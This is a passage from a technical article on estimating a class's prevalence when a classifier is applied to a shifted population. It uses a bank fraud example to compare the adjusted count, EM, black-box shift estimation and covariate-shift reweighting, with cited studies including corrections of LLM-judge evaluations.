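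Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the two findings in *Exactness at Inference*. They argue that networks diverge, producing ever more extreme outputs, when they have few inputs and nothing in their design limits the output. Networks tend to settle on a constant when they have many inputs, when they rescale the signals between layers, or when the output must be a probability. To illustrate divergence, they trained small networks to reproduce the curve x² between −3 and 3. Outside this range, a network built from ReLU units continued in a straight line, while one built from sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Rocha and colleagues consider the constant in some ways more dangerous, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible number than an absurd one.

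Hein and colleagues proved that a classifier's raw score can grow without limit far from its training data, which leaves the predicted probability close to 0% or 100%. A small network that uses the payment amount directly as an input is likely to behave this way, whereas a large network that rescales its signals is more likely to predict roughly the class proportions in its training data.

Many fraud classifiers combine hundreds of decision trees. Each tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the amount is over €1,000, into final groups called leaves. Every case in a leaf gets the same score, usually the share of positives among the training cases there. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski, 2026) shows that when trees predict quantities, their predictions for inputs outside the training range go flat,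 stay within the range of the training outcomes, and are often overconfident.

A classification tree has the same structure, because every payment in a leaf gets the same score. Suppose one leaf holds all night-time payments above €1,000, and 30 of the 50 such payments at home were fraudulent. Any night-time payment above €1,000 then scores 60%, whether the amount is €1,001 or €1 million. If 10.4% of genuine payments abroad ended up in such a leaf, and the classifier flagged 1% of the others, f would be 11.3%. Combined trees also give flat predictions far from the training data, because a sum of flat predictions is flat.

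The predictions of newer models for tables can also flatten out far from the training data. TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables, reads a labelled table and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. *From Tables to Time* (2025) used it for forecasting and reports that its predictions stay within or close to the range of the values it was given, even when the true values move outside it. Nguyen and colleagues argue that such a network's predictions approach the same constant for all cases as they get further from the labelled table, but they present this as an idealised limit that real data sets are unlikely to reach.

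These behaviours produce different patterns in the scores. Divergence puts many cases at almost exactly 0% or 100%. If the share of flagged payments scoring 99.9% is much higher than the share among known frauds in the training population, an increase in the old kind of fraud cannot explain it. Tree models produce spikes in the score distribution because they give large groups of different payments exactly the same score.

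### Shortcut features

A classifier can misclassify even inputs within the usual range, because training favors any feature that correlates with the label in the training data, including features that have nothing to do with what makes a case positive. Researchers call reliance on these unrelated features shortcut learning.

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular collection of about 45,000 real and fake news articles, on which researchers regularly report accuracies above 98%. All the real articles came from one news agency, Reuters, and the fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The agency's name appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. A classifier that received only the subject heading sorted every article correctly, because the two groups used different headings. A classifier that relied on the agency's name would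 mark close to 100% of honest articles from other newspapers as fake.

Verma tried to remove the obvious shortcuts by deleting the subject headings, the agency's name and duplicate articles, but the F1 score fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. F1 combines precision and the true positive rate into a number from 0 to 1. Deleting the 1,000 most informative words still left the score at 0.926, because the classifier could recognise the publishers' house style. Verma then applied the classifiers to a separate collection of short political claims that fact-checkers had rated. The classifiers scored a randomly chosen false claim above a true one only 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

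This failure is worse than that of the phishing filters, which still ranked the emails well, so a better threshold would have fixed most of the problem. No threshold helps a classifier that can no longer rank cases. A more powerful model did not help either. On topics missing from the training data, a pretrained neural network lost 12.9 points of average precision, a measure of ranking quality, while a simpler model lost 5.2. The neural network had scored almost perfectly on held-out data from the familiar topics. Detectors of social-media bots have similar trouble with quirks of the data sets their developers train them on.

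A weaker shortcut than the agency's name could also produce the bank's 12%. Suppose that at home a foreign billing address appears on 1% of genuine payments and 26% of frauds, and that the classifier adds up the evidence from separate features. In the bell-curve example, such an address raises a payment's score by about 1.1 standard deviations. Nearly all of the foreign bank's customers have one, so almost the whole curve of genuine payments would move up by the amount needed for an 11.3% false positive rate, even though living abroad is not evidence that these customers are criminals.

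A shortcut's effect on the scores looks like any other shift of the whole curve. The evidence for a shortcut is a feature that separates the training data from the new population almost perfectly and also carries a lot of weight in the classifier. The direction of the errors is sometimes a clue too. In one of the exceptions that Kang and colleagues found, a network that estimated people's ages from photographs guessed higher ages when they added specks of noise, instead of falling back on the average age. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

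### Data faults

Recording faults, like the time-zone mix-up described earlier, are often easier to fix than an unfamiliar population. Three other kinds are common.

The foreign bank might store amounts in cents, so that a €40 grocery bill reaches the classifier as 4,000. Hein and colleagues' noise experiment also multiplied inputs by a constant, but the factor here is 100, more than three times the largest typical factor they needed. The comparison is rough, because they used image classifiers and scaled every input at once. A ReLU network might still score the grocery bill close to 0% or 100%, depending on the slope in that region. Trees would put it in the leaf for the largest amounts, along with most other payments. Either way, the scores would change abruptly for all of that bank's records, including those of customers with ordinary habits.

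Computer systems often fill in a missing value with a code such as 0, −1 or 999, and a classifier treats the code like any other value. For example, a bank's classifier might use the number of days since a customer's first payment. If the bank buys a foreign bank, its system has no history for the new customers and may enter 0. In the training data, 0 meant a brand-new account, which criminals often use, so the foreign bank's long-standing customers would look like the riskiest kind of customer in the training data.

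Hakim and colleagues found a fault of this kind in rules that check whether an email's sender has published certain technical records. Large organisations often publish them only for their main domain, which also covers mail from its subdomains. A rule that required a record for the exact address treated such mail as suspicious, and it flagged 37 of 180 legitimate emails. The number fell to 13 after they changed the rules to follow the email standards, including by treating a failed lookup as unknown instead of missing. Both versions flagged all 140 phishing emails, so the first version's extra flags were all false. Seven of the remaining 13 came from senders whose domains no longer existed, which would be a warning sign in new mail but here only reflected the age of the collection. Gaps and mismatches in records have also seriously harmed people, as when Michigan's automated system wrongly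 accused thousands of unemployment claimants of fraud.

A missing-value fault shows up as a second peak in the distribution of scores. Payments with the missing-value code cluster there, while payments with a real value have about the same score distribution as in the training data.

**New categories.** Some inputs are names instead of numbers, such as the shop or the type of card. Many classifiers represent each shop by a set of numbers learned from its past payments. Rocha and colleagues point out that such models have no learned numbers for anything absent from the training data. Developers usually give all unknown names one shared value or no value.

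At home, a payment to a familiar supermarket gets a low score partly because the training data contains thousands of genuine payments there. Abroad, none of the supermarkets are in the training data, so genuine payments get higher scores. The rise would be larger still if developers trained the shared value for unfamiliar shops on the few that were too rare at home to have numbers of their own, and fraud was common at those shops. The lowest scores would then almost disappear abroad, even for ordinary grocery shopping.

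## Correcting the rate when only the prevalence has changed

Under label shift, none of these faults occurs, because the bank's true positive rate t stays at 80% and its false positive rate f stays at 1%. The prevalence π is then the only unknown in the flag-rate equation.

### The adjusted count

Solving r = tπ + f(1 − π) for π takes three steps:

1. Collect the terms that contain π: r = f + (t − f)π.
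2. Subtract f from both sides: r − f = (t − f)π.
3. Divide by t − f: π = (r − f)/(t − f).

The bank's flag rate of 12% is 11 points above the 1% that the classifier would flag if there were no fraud. Each percentage point of fraud adds t − f, or 0.79 points, to the flag rate, so the corrected fraud rate is 11 divided by 0.79, or 13.9%.

Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator, and machine-learning researchers call it the adjusted count. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher Consistency for Prior Probability Shift*, notes that it dates back to at least the 1960s. The formula can give impossible answers, such as an estimated prevalence of −0.6% if the classifier flagged only 0.5% of the new payments. According to Tasche, this can happen because the shift is not label shift, because the estimates of t and f are poor, or because the classifier learned its scores from too little data.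 Analysts often replace a negative estimate with zero, which hides evidence of these problems.

### How precise the estimate is

The bank measured f on 99,000 genuine payments, so it knows f at home almost exactly. If it had checked only 1,000 and found 10 false flags, it would still estimate f at 1%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With a flag rate of 12%, these limits give prevalences of 14.5% and 13.0%. With the home flag rate of 1.79%, they give 1.6% and just under zero, so the bank could not rule out that it had no fraud at all. A small error in f matters far more at home because false flags make up more than half of all flags there.

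Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the adjusted count, which also allows for error in r and t:

variance = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)²

Here n is the number of new cases, m₀ the number of real negatives used to measure f, and m₁ the number of real positives used to measure t. For 100,000 new payments, 1,000 genuine payments and 100 frauds, the formula gives:

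| Flag rate | Estimated prevalence | 95% margin | Share of variance from r | From f | From t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 13.9% | ±1.6 points | 3% | 19% | 79% |
| 1.79% | 1.0% | ±0.8 points | 2% | 97% | 2% |

When fraud is rare, nearly all the uncertainty comes from f, so the bank should spend its labelling budget mostly on genuine payments. At a flag rate of 1.79%, the margin is smallest with about 25 genuine payments per fraud, but at 12% it is smallest with about three for every two frauds. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample to get rough error rates, then using those rates to divide the remaining budget.

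These margins cover only sampling error and assume that t and f are the same abroad. *Generalized Bayes Quantification Learning under Dataset Shift* (Fiksel, Datta and colleagues, 2021) explains why that may be false. An error rate is an average over all the kinds of case in a class, and the mix of kinds can change.

Suppose that 95% of genuine payments at home are routine and 5% are unusual, and that the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of the routine ones and 10.5% of the unusual ones, so f is 1%. If half of the genuine payments abroad are unusual, f is 5.5% there, and the 12% flag rate implies a prevalence of 8.7%, well below the interval of 13.0% to 14.5%. To estimate how many children die of each cause, Fiksel and colleagues re-estimate the error rates from a small labelled sample of the target population.

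### Expectation-maximisation

The adjusted count uses only whether each payment was flagged, so a payment that scores 99% counts the same as one just above the threshold. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) proposes a method that uses the scores, provided that they are probabilities. It is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for estimation when part of the data is missing, in this case the labels.

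1. Start with the prevalence in the source population as the estimate.
2. Rescore every new case as if the current estimate were the true prevalence. To do this, multiply the case's odds of being positive by the ratio of the current odds to the source odds.
3. Average the new scores. The average is the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Each round makes the new data more probable under the estimated prevalence. The procedure stops when the average score equals the prevalence used to compute the scores, and at that point no small change to the estimate would improve the fit.

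Suppose the bank's classifier gives only two scores, 44.7% for flagged payments and 0.2% for the others, and that these are the correct probabilities at home. Starting from the source prevalence of 1%, successive rounds of rescoring give average scores of 5.5%, 10.9%, 13.0%, 13.7%, 13.8% and finally 13.9%. The 5.5% is the covariate-shift figure from earlier, because rescoring with the source prevalence leaves the scores unchanged. The 13.9% is the adjusted count. The two methods must agree when there are only two scores, but with a full range of scores EM can use more information than the adjusted count.

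Saerens and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with two classes. They trained a neural network on 500 cases of each class, then applied it to sets of 1,000 cases where one class made up 10% to 90% of the total. When the true share was 10%, EM gave 14.7% on average and the adjusted count gave 18.1%. When it was 90%, they gave 85.6% and 80.9%. Both methods erred towards the training set's 50%. One likely reason is that the researchers measured the network's error rates on the training cases. A classifier usually does better on those than on new cases, so the estimates of f are too low and those of t too high. The bank should measure t and f on labelled payments that it did not use for training.

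They also describe a statistical test of whether the prevalence has changed, which compares how well the old and new estimates fit the data. In their experiment, it detected the change in all ten runs at every share except 50%, where the prevalence had not changed. But the test assumes label shift. If the only change were that genuine payments abroad scored higher, a fraud share above 1% would fit the scores better than 1% would, so the test would still indicate a change in prevalence.

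### Black-box shift estimation

Many classifiers sort cases into more than two classes. The bank, for example, might want to distinguish stolen cards, fake shops and genuine payments. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proposed black-box shift estimation, which extends the adjusted count to any number of classes. It needs a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier assigns cases of each true class to each predicted class. Each predicted class gives one flag-rate equation, so with three classes, solving the three equations together gives the three prevalences.

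The method estimates a weight for each class, equal to the class's prevalence in the target population divided by its prevalence in the source population. The equations for the bank's two classes are 0.008w₁ + 0.0099w₀ = 0.12 for flagged payments and 0.002w₁ + 0.9801w₀ = 0.88 for the others. The four coefficients on the left are the cells of the bank's original table as shares of all payments. The solution is w₁ = 13.9 for frauds and w₀ = 0.87 for genuine payments. The bank could then retrain its classifier with each labelled fraud counting 13.9 times and each genuine payment 0.87 times, so that the training data match the new mix.

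"Black box" means that the method needs only the classifier's predictions. Lipton and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true value as the data grow, provided the confusion matrix is invertible. This holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or its scores are uncalibrated. With two classes, the matrix is invertible whenever t and f differ.

### Which estimators would be right with unlimited data

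Tasche proposes Fisher consistency as a minimum requirement, because a method can do well in a few experiments and still be wrong in principle. A Fisher-consistent method would give exactly the right prevalence if it were applied to the whole population instead of a sample. Tasche proves that the adjusted count and EM both meet this requirement under label shift.

CDE-Iterate, a method from 2009, does not. It retrains the classifier to make as few errors as possible at the current estimate of the prevalence, then takes the share of cases that the new classifier marks positive as the next estimate. In earlier experiments, it was at least as accurate as the adjusted count. But each round still uses a raw count, uncorrected for the classifier's errors. Suppose that the bank's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, as before, and that 1% of payments are fraudulent. A classifier that minimises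 errors at such a low prevalence flags a payment only on strong evidence, so it misses about half of the frauds and flags almost no legitimate payments. Its count is therefore too low, the lower estimate makes the next classifier stricter, and the procedure settles at about 0.5%, however much data it has.

EM also remains correct under a somewhat broader kind of shift, which Tasche calls "invariant density ratio". The mix of payments may change among both frauds and genuine payments, as long as the ratio of each kind of payment's frequency among frauds to its frequency among genuine payments stays the same. For example, night-time payments could become more common in both groups by the same factor. EM uses only these ratios, whereas the adjusted count depends on t and f, which can both change with the mix.

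Fisher consistency is a weak requirement, as Tasche acknowledges, because it does not indicate how large the errors will be in a realistically sized sample.

### Weak classifiers and miscalibrated scores

The adjusted count divides by t − f, so it becomes unstable when t and f are close. With the bank's classifier, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate changes the estimated prevalence by about 1.3 points. If the classifier caught 15% of frauds and flagged 10% of genuine payments, the same error would change it by 20 points. Black-box shift estimation has the same weakness. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that inverting the confusion matrix can amplify slight errors in the matrix.

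EM depends instead on calibration, which means that, for example, 5% of payments scored 5% are fraudulent. When positives are rare, small errors in the low scores matter a lot, because most cases have low scores. In the two-score example, suppose the classifier gave unflagged payments a score of 0.4% instead of the correct 0.2%. Few people would notice the error, but EM's estimate would be 18.8% instead of 13.9%. If the classifier gave them 1%, the same as the source prevalence, unflagged payments would provide no evidence that fraud was rare, and EM's estimate would rise to 100%. The adjusted count would be 13.9% in every case, because it doesn't use the scores.

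This may explain why comparisons of the two methods have disagreed. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) reports that naively applying maximum likelihood, the approach EM carries out, does worse than black-box shift estimation. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, conclude from earlier experiments that EM is the most accurate method once a separate step has recalibrated the scores. They also propose a method that needs a weaker form of calibration. It first accepts the classifier's labels for the cases it is most confident about, then works through the others in order of confidence, updating the estimated prevalence after each one. It beat EM on two standard image collections at several levels of label shift. Researchers know that label shift holds in such experiments, so the results show which method uses the data best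 but not which is safest when the assumption fails.

### Comparing two thresholds

The bank can check one consequence of label shift without labels. Using a stricter threshold gives a second classifier with its own t and f, and under label shift both classifiers should give the same prevalence. Tasche points out that significantly different answers suggest that the assumption is wrong.

Suppose that at a stricter threshold the bank's classifier catches 50% of frauds at home and wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine payments. If 13.9% of the new payments are fraudulent, the classifier should flag 0.5 × 13.9% + 0.001 × 86.1%, or 7.0%, of them at that threshold, but it flags only 1.5%.

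| Threshold | True positive rate at home | False positive rate at home | Flag rate expected at 13.9% prevalence | Actual flag rate | Implied prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 80% | 1% | 12% | 12% | 13.9% |
| Stricter | 50% | 0.1% | 7.0% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Chance cannot explain the gap, because with the bank's 1,000 labelled frauds and 99,000 genuine payments, sampling error in the strict threshold's error rates would move the 2.8% only to between about 2.6% and 3.0%. At least one of the error rates has therefore changed, and the bank has to give up the 13.9%. It cannot rely on the 2.8% either, because that figure also assumes that the error rates at home apply abroad. If the bank assumes only that the strict threshold still catches at least half of all frauds, the prevalence is at most 1.5%/50%, or 3.0%. This limit holds whatever the false-flag rate, since false flags could only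 make the true prevalence lower.

The test also detects the simplest kind of artefact, in which genuine payments abroad all score somewhat higher. In the bell-curve example with fraud still at 1%, a threshold that flags 0.1% of genuine payments at home would flag about 2.9% of payments abroad. That would imply a prevalence of 5.3%, compared with 13.9% at the usual threshold.

The bank can compare more than two thresholds. Under label shift, the distribution of scores abroad is a mixture, in some proportion, of the home distributions for frauds and genuine payments. Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, use this to estimate prevalence. They divide the scores into bins and find which proportions could have produced the number of cases in each bin, with an interval that allows for error in both the labelled and the unlabelled data. They also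 note that the method doesn't need full label shift, because payments may look different abroad as long as frauds and genuine payments each keep the same distribution of scores. If no mixture comes close to fitting the bins, even this weaker assumption is false.

A good fit does not prove the assumption is true. Suppose fraud abroad is still at 1%, but 13.1% of genuine payments there come from customers whose habits happen to give them exactly the same distribution of scores as frauds at home. Every threshold would then imply a prevalence of 13.9%, and the fit would be perfect. An exact match is unlikely, but a close one would be enough for the test to miss the difference in a modest sample.

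### How the correction has worked in practice

Developers often use one large language model to judge another's answers, and report the share it marks as correct. This share is a flag rate, with correct answers as the positives. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. With this judge, the raw share is too high when fewer than 75% of the answers are correct, and too low when more are. They ran 10,000 simulated evaluations at each level of accuracy, each with 1,000 answers to judge and 200 labelled answers. At all but a few levels, the usual 95% confidence interval for the raw share almost never contained the true accuracy. The interval for the adjusted count contained it about 95% of the time.

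They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini judged the same comparisons, and they used a random 10% of the human votes to measure its error rates. For six models, the corrected intervals contained the true share of wins 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. For all seven judges they examined there, estimating the share directly from the same number of human votes would have been more precise. On an easier benchmark, the corrected judge did better than human votes alone.

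The random split came from a single population, so the experiment could not show whether a judge's error rates carry over to different material. In another simulation, Lee and colleagues varied the share of correct answers in the labelled data while keeping the judge's error rates the same. The adjusted count remained unbiased, but other corrections became biased, including prediction-powered inference, which subtracts the judge's average error on labelled cases from the raw share. However, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the adjusted count in large samples when the labelled cases are a random sample of the target population.

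Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had to apply error rates to material unlike the labelled cases. To estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make the same criticism, they used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to compare 65,704 pairs of comments. On 164 hand-labelled pairs, the model recognised 61 of 70 matching pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94, so t was 87.1% and f was 3.2%. The correction lowered the share of matches between two human reviewers from 6.0% to 3.4%, with a 95% interval from 0% to 7.7%. Between two different AI reviewers, the share rose only from 20.7% to 20.9%.

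None of the 164 labelled pairs came from two human reviewers, and Kim and colleagues call the assumption that the error rates carry over to such pairs plausible but untested. One reason for doubt is that the labelled non-matching pairs included a larger share of difficult ones, in which both comments concern the same part of the paper but make different criticisms. These made up 27 (29%) of the 94 labelled non-matching pairs but, according to the judge, only about 9% of the non-matching pairs from two human reviewers. If all three wrong matches were difficult pairs, f would be about 1% for human reviewers, and the corrected share of matches between them would be 5.9% instead of 3.4%. AI reviewers would still agree with each other more often than human reviewers do, but less than four times as often instead of about six times.

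A correction also needs a classifier that responds to what is being counted. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automated check on an AI agent that takes food and drink orders in conversation. The check flagged none of a batch of 100 conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. With a flag rate of zero, the adjusted count cannot be above zero, whatever the error rates are. A language model scored each conversation and often noted suspected faults, but the developers had connected the system so that the check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke one of a few fixed rules. For the defects the reviewers found, t and f were both essentially zero, so the flag rate contained no information about how common they were.

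They also calculated the true defect rate if a check that catches only about a fifth of defects flagged 10% of conversations. With no false positives, the true rate would be 45% if the check caught 22% of defects and 56% if it caught 18%. With a 5% false positive rate, the range would be 29% to 38%. They present these figures as rough illustrations because nobody had measured the false positive rate, and the true positive rate came from recurring patterns of defects rather than single conversations.

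The clearest test of whether error rates carry over comes from road safety, where some crash records do not show whether an animal was involved. In *Recovering Hidden Wildlife-Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data*, Bello, Mwakalonge and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise animal crashes from other details, using 4.9 million records from four US states. They first drew test sets from the same data as the training records, varying the share of animal crashes from 2% to 20%. Counting flags gave an average error of 1.27 percentage points in the estimated share, compared with 0.08 points for the adjusted count and 0.06 for EM. Label shift held in this test because the researchers changed only the mix of the two classes.

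They then trained on three states at a time and estimated the share in the fourth:

| State | Recorded share of animal crashes | Estimate from the other three states |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| Utah | 4.4% | Within one point |
| Iowa | 14.0% | 1% to 3% |
| Illinois | 5.3% | About 0% |

The classifiers still ranked the crashes well, scoring a randomly chosen animal crash above a randomly chosen non-animal crash more than 96% of the time in every state. But the scores had shifted. In Illinois they were so low that the best threshold was 0.017, whereas Bello and colleagues' rule for setting thresholds gave 0.41. The adjusted count and EM also failed together, so comparing them would not have exposed the problem.

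Part of the gap may come from definitions, since Iowa and Illinois also count some crashes with domestic animals, but this cannot explain most of it. An earlier study found that domestic animals accounted for 31% of animal-related crash reports in Texas, and removing that share from Iowa's figure would still leave 9.6%. A more likely cause is that Iowa uses a shortened report for animal crashes, which leaves details such as weather and lighting blank. The researchers filled gaps in the shared data with typical values, so many of Iowa's animal crashes probably resembled ordinary ones in the data, which lowered the true positive rate of a classifier trained elsewhere.

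An estimate of zero for Illinois is easy to reject, because the state recorded 93,097 animal crashes in six years. The estimate of 1% to 3% for Iowa is more likely to mislead. Colorado and Utah both have shares of around 4%, so without Iowa's own records nobody would have had much reason to doubt that estimate.

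## Estimating the rate when the kinds of cases have changed

In Iowa, animal crashes looked different in the data, so error rates measured in other states did not apply there. The bank could have the same problem even with good records, because its new customers pay differently.

Suppose that 95% of the labelled payments at home were made in shops, where 0.5% were fraudulent, and 5% were made online, where 10.5% were fraudulent. The overall prevalence at home is then 1%. If the new customers make 60% of their payments online and both fraud rates stay the same, the prevalence abroad is 0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 10.5%, or 6.5%. This is a real rise in fraud, which a perfect classifier would also detect.

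Suppose also that the bank's classifier catches 80% of frauds of both kinds, but wrongly flags far more genuine payments online than in shops:

| | Share of payments at home | Share abroad | Fraudulent | Genuine payments wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In shops | 95% | 40% | 0.5% | 0.46% |
| Online | 5% | 60% | 10.5% | 12.3% |

The flag rate is then 1.79% at home and 12% abroad. Real frauds account for 5.2 of the 12 percentage points, and false flags for the other 6.8. The classifier is as accurate on each kind of payment as before, but its overall false positive rate f rises from 1% to 7.3%, because genuine payments abroad are mostly of the kind it more often flags wrongly. The adjusted count, which still uses 1%, gives a prevalence of 13.9%, more than twice the true figure.

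*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), which is about language models that grade other AI systems, proves a general formula for this effect. When the mix of cases changes, an error rate changes by the covariance between how much more common each kind of case becomes and how often the classifier gets that kind wrong. For the bank's genuine payments, the covariance is 6.3 points, exactly the rise in f. It would be zero if the classifier made mistakes equally often on both kinds. Asking the model several times and taking a majority vote does not reliably reduce the bias and can increase it, because voting makes the model more consistently right on cases it usually gets right and more consistently wrong on cases it usually gets wrong.

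### Averaging probabilities

Under covariate shift, the bank can look up how often each kind of payment was fraudulent at home and average those figures over the new mix. With two inputs, the place of payment and the flag, there are four kinds:

| Kind of payment | Share abroad | Fraudulent at home | Contribution to the prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, flagged | 0.3% | 46.4% | 0.2 points |
| Shop, not flagged | 39.7% | 0.1% | 0.04 points |
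| Online, flagged | 11.7% | 43.2% | 5.0 points |
| Online, not flagged | 48.3% | 2.6% | 1.3 points |

The contributions add up to 6.5%, the true prevalence. Real payments have too many inputs for such a table, so analysts instead check on labelled cases that the classifier's scores are calibrated, then average the scores. Researchers call this method "probabilistic classify and count".

### Reweighting the labelled cases

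The bank can get the same answer without scoring the new payments. It weights each labelled payment by the share of that kind of payment abroad divided by its share at home. The weight is 0.4/0.95, or about 0.42, for shop payments and 0.6/0.05, or 12, for online ones. The 475 shop frauds in the labelled data then count as 200 and the 525 online frauds as 6,300, for a total of 6,500 frauds per 100,000 payments.

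Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends mostly on the 5,000 online payments. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. The bank's 100,000 labelled payments give the same precision as about 13,600 equally weighted ones.

The same weights can also correct the adjusted count. Damke and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification under Structural Covariate Shift*, study networks such as scientific papers linked by citations, where the labelled papers may come from a different part of the network than the unlabelled ones. Under covariate shift, an error rate in the target population equals a weighted average of the classifier's errors over the labelled cases of one class. For the bank, the weighted false positive rate is 7.3%, so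 the adjusted count becomes (12 − 7.3)/(80 − 7.3), or 6.5%.

The reweighted adjusted count still uses the flag rate abroad, so it can respond to a rise in fraud beyond what the change in mix would produce. If the fraud rate had also doubled both in shops and online, the true prevalence would be 13% and the flag rate 16.4%. The reweighted adjusted count would give 12.6%, but averaging probabilities would give 8.3% and reweighting alone would still give 6.5%.

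Damke and Hüllermeier applied the weights to a more refined correction, which fits the whole distribution of scores. They tested it on five networks, estimating the share of each topic or product category among 100 nodes gathered by wandering along the links from a starting point. On a citation network of machine-learning papers, with one common type of classifier, the average error per topic fell from 4.1 percentage points to 3.7. When they gave no weight to labelled papers outside the neighbourhood, the error rose to 4.3 because too few labelled papers were left. Across the five networks, moderate weights usually helped a little.

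### Why dropping an input can break the assumption

If the bank had kept only the flags and not the place of payment, its estimate for the new customers would be the earlier covariate-shift figure of 5.5%, about one percentage point too low. Unflagged payments abroad are mostly online, and 1.5% of them are fraudulent, seven times the share among unflagged payments at home. Covariate shift therefore fails for the flag alone, although it holds for the flag and the place together.

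Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, calls covariate shift fragile for this reason. In his example, each case has one measurement, which follows a bell curve in each class, and the curve for positives is 1.5 standard deviations higher than the curve for negatives. In the source population 30% of cases are positive, and in the target population the measurements are much higher on average. With his numbers, averaging the exact probabilities gives a prevalence of 76%. If the measurement is first reduced to a yes-or-no flag, split at the point where a case is as likely to be positive as negative, averaging gives 63%.

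He also proves that covariate shift carries over from the full set of inputs to a smaller set, for every possible new mix of familiar cases, only if the smaller set predicts the label as well as the full set does. A calibrated probability based on all the inputs meets this condition, but a flag almost never does. Label shift, by contrast, carries over to any summary of the inputs, even the flag alone.

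A smaller set of inputs can work for a particular shift. In the bank's example, the place of payment alone gives 6.5%, because nothing else about the mix has changed. If the new customers also shopped at different hours, and the hour affected the risk of fraud, the place of payment would no longer be enough. The bank therefore has to include every input that both affects the risk of fraud and differs between the populations, but it can't prove from the unlabelled data that it has recorded them all.

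### Overlap

Both estimators use the fraud rate of each kind of payment at home, so they only work if each kind occurs there. Suppose that 30% of the new payments go through a mobile wallet that the bank never offered at home, and that the other 70% have the mix of shop and online payments described above. The familiar payments contribute 0.7 × 6.5% = 4.55 percentage points to the prevalence. The wallet payments can add anything from 0 to 30 points, so the prevalence is between 4.55% and 34.55%.

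Wallet payments make up 30% of the new population but none of the training data, so reweighting would give them a weight of 30% divided by zero, which makes the problem obvious. Averaging the classifier's probabilities makes the problem easy to miss, because the classifier still scores wallet payments, and those scores may reflect little more than the fraud share in its training set.

Having very few labelled cases of some kind is nearly as bad as having none. If 10 of the 100,000 labelled payments had used the wallet, each would have a weight of 3,000, and a single fraud among them would raise the estimate by three percentage points. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) gives a lower limit on the standard error of such estimates. If a region holds a share α of the target population but only a share β of n labelled cases, the standard error is at least σα/√(βn), where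 σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in that region. For the bank's online payments this limit is 0.26 points, so the 95% margin is at least about half a point. With 50 labelled online payments instead of 5,000, the minimum margin would be ten times as wide.

Effective sample size can be high even when overlap is poor. Landesberg and Narayan tried to judge new versions of a chatbot by reweighting answers from an older version. For the three versions that really differed, only 19% to 49% of the old answers were of the kind that made up 90% of the new version's output. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the actual sample size to over 80%, yet the estimates put pairs of versions in the right order only 47% of the time, no better than guessing. The weights were also unreliable, so poor overlap was not the only cause of the errors.

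### Which property stays the same

An analyst who has only scores for the new population has to decide what to carry over from the labelled data. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) describes two options. The analyst can carry over the calibration curve, which is the share of positives at each score, and average the resulting probabilities. Alternatively, the analyst can carry over the distribution of scores within each class, then use the adjusted count or fit a mixture of the two distributions.

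The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose that 7.0% of the new payments score above the bank's stricter threshold, as label shift predicted in the earlier comparison of thresholds, and not the 1.5% found there:

| Score | Share of frauds at home | Share of genuine payments at home | Fraudulent at home | Share of payments abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 0.1% | 83.5% | 7.0% |
| Middle | 30% | 0.9% | 25.2% | 5.0% |
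| Low | 20% | 99% | 0.2% | 88.0% |

If the score distributions of frauds and genuine payments are stable, a mix of 13.9% frauds and 86.1% genuine payments fits the last column exactly. If the calibration curve is stable instead, the prevalence is 7.3% (7.0% × 83.5% + 5.0% × 25.2% + 88.0% × 0.2%). Both estimates fit the scores equally well.

Averaging can never give a figure outside the range of the calibration curve, and it understates large changes in the rate when each class keeps the same score distribution. Even if every new payment were fraudulent, half would score high, 30% in the middle and 20% low, and the average would be only 49%. Methods that assume these distributions are stable magnify any change in the scores and can give estimates of 0% or 100%.

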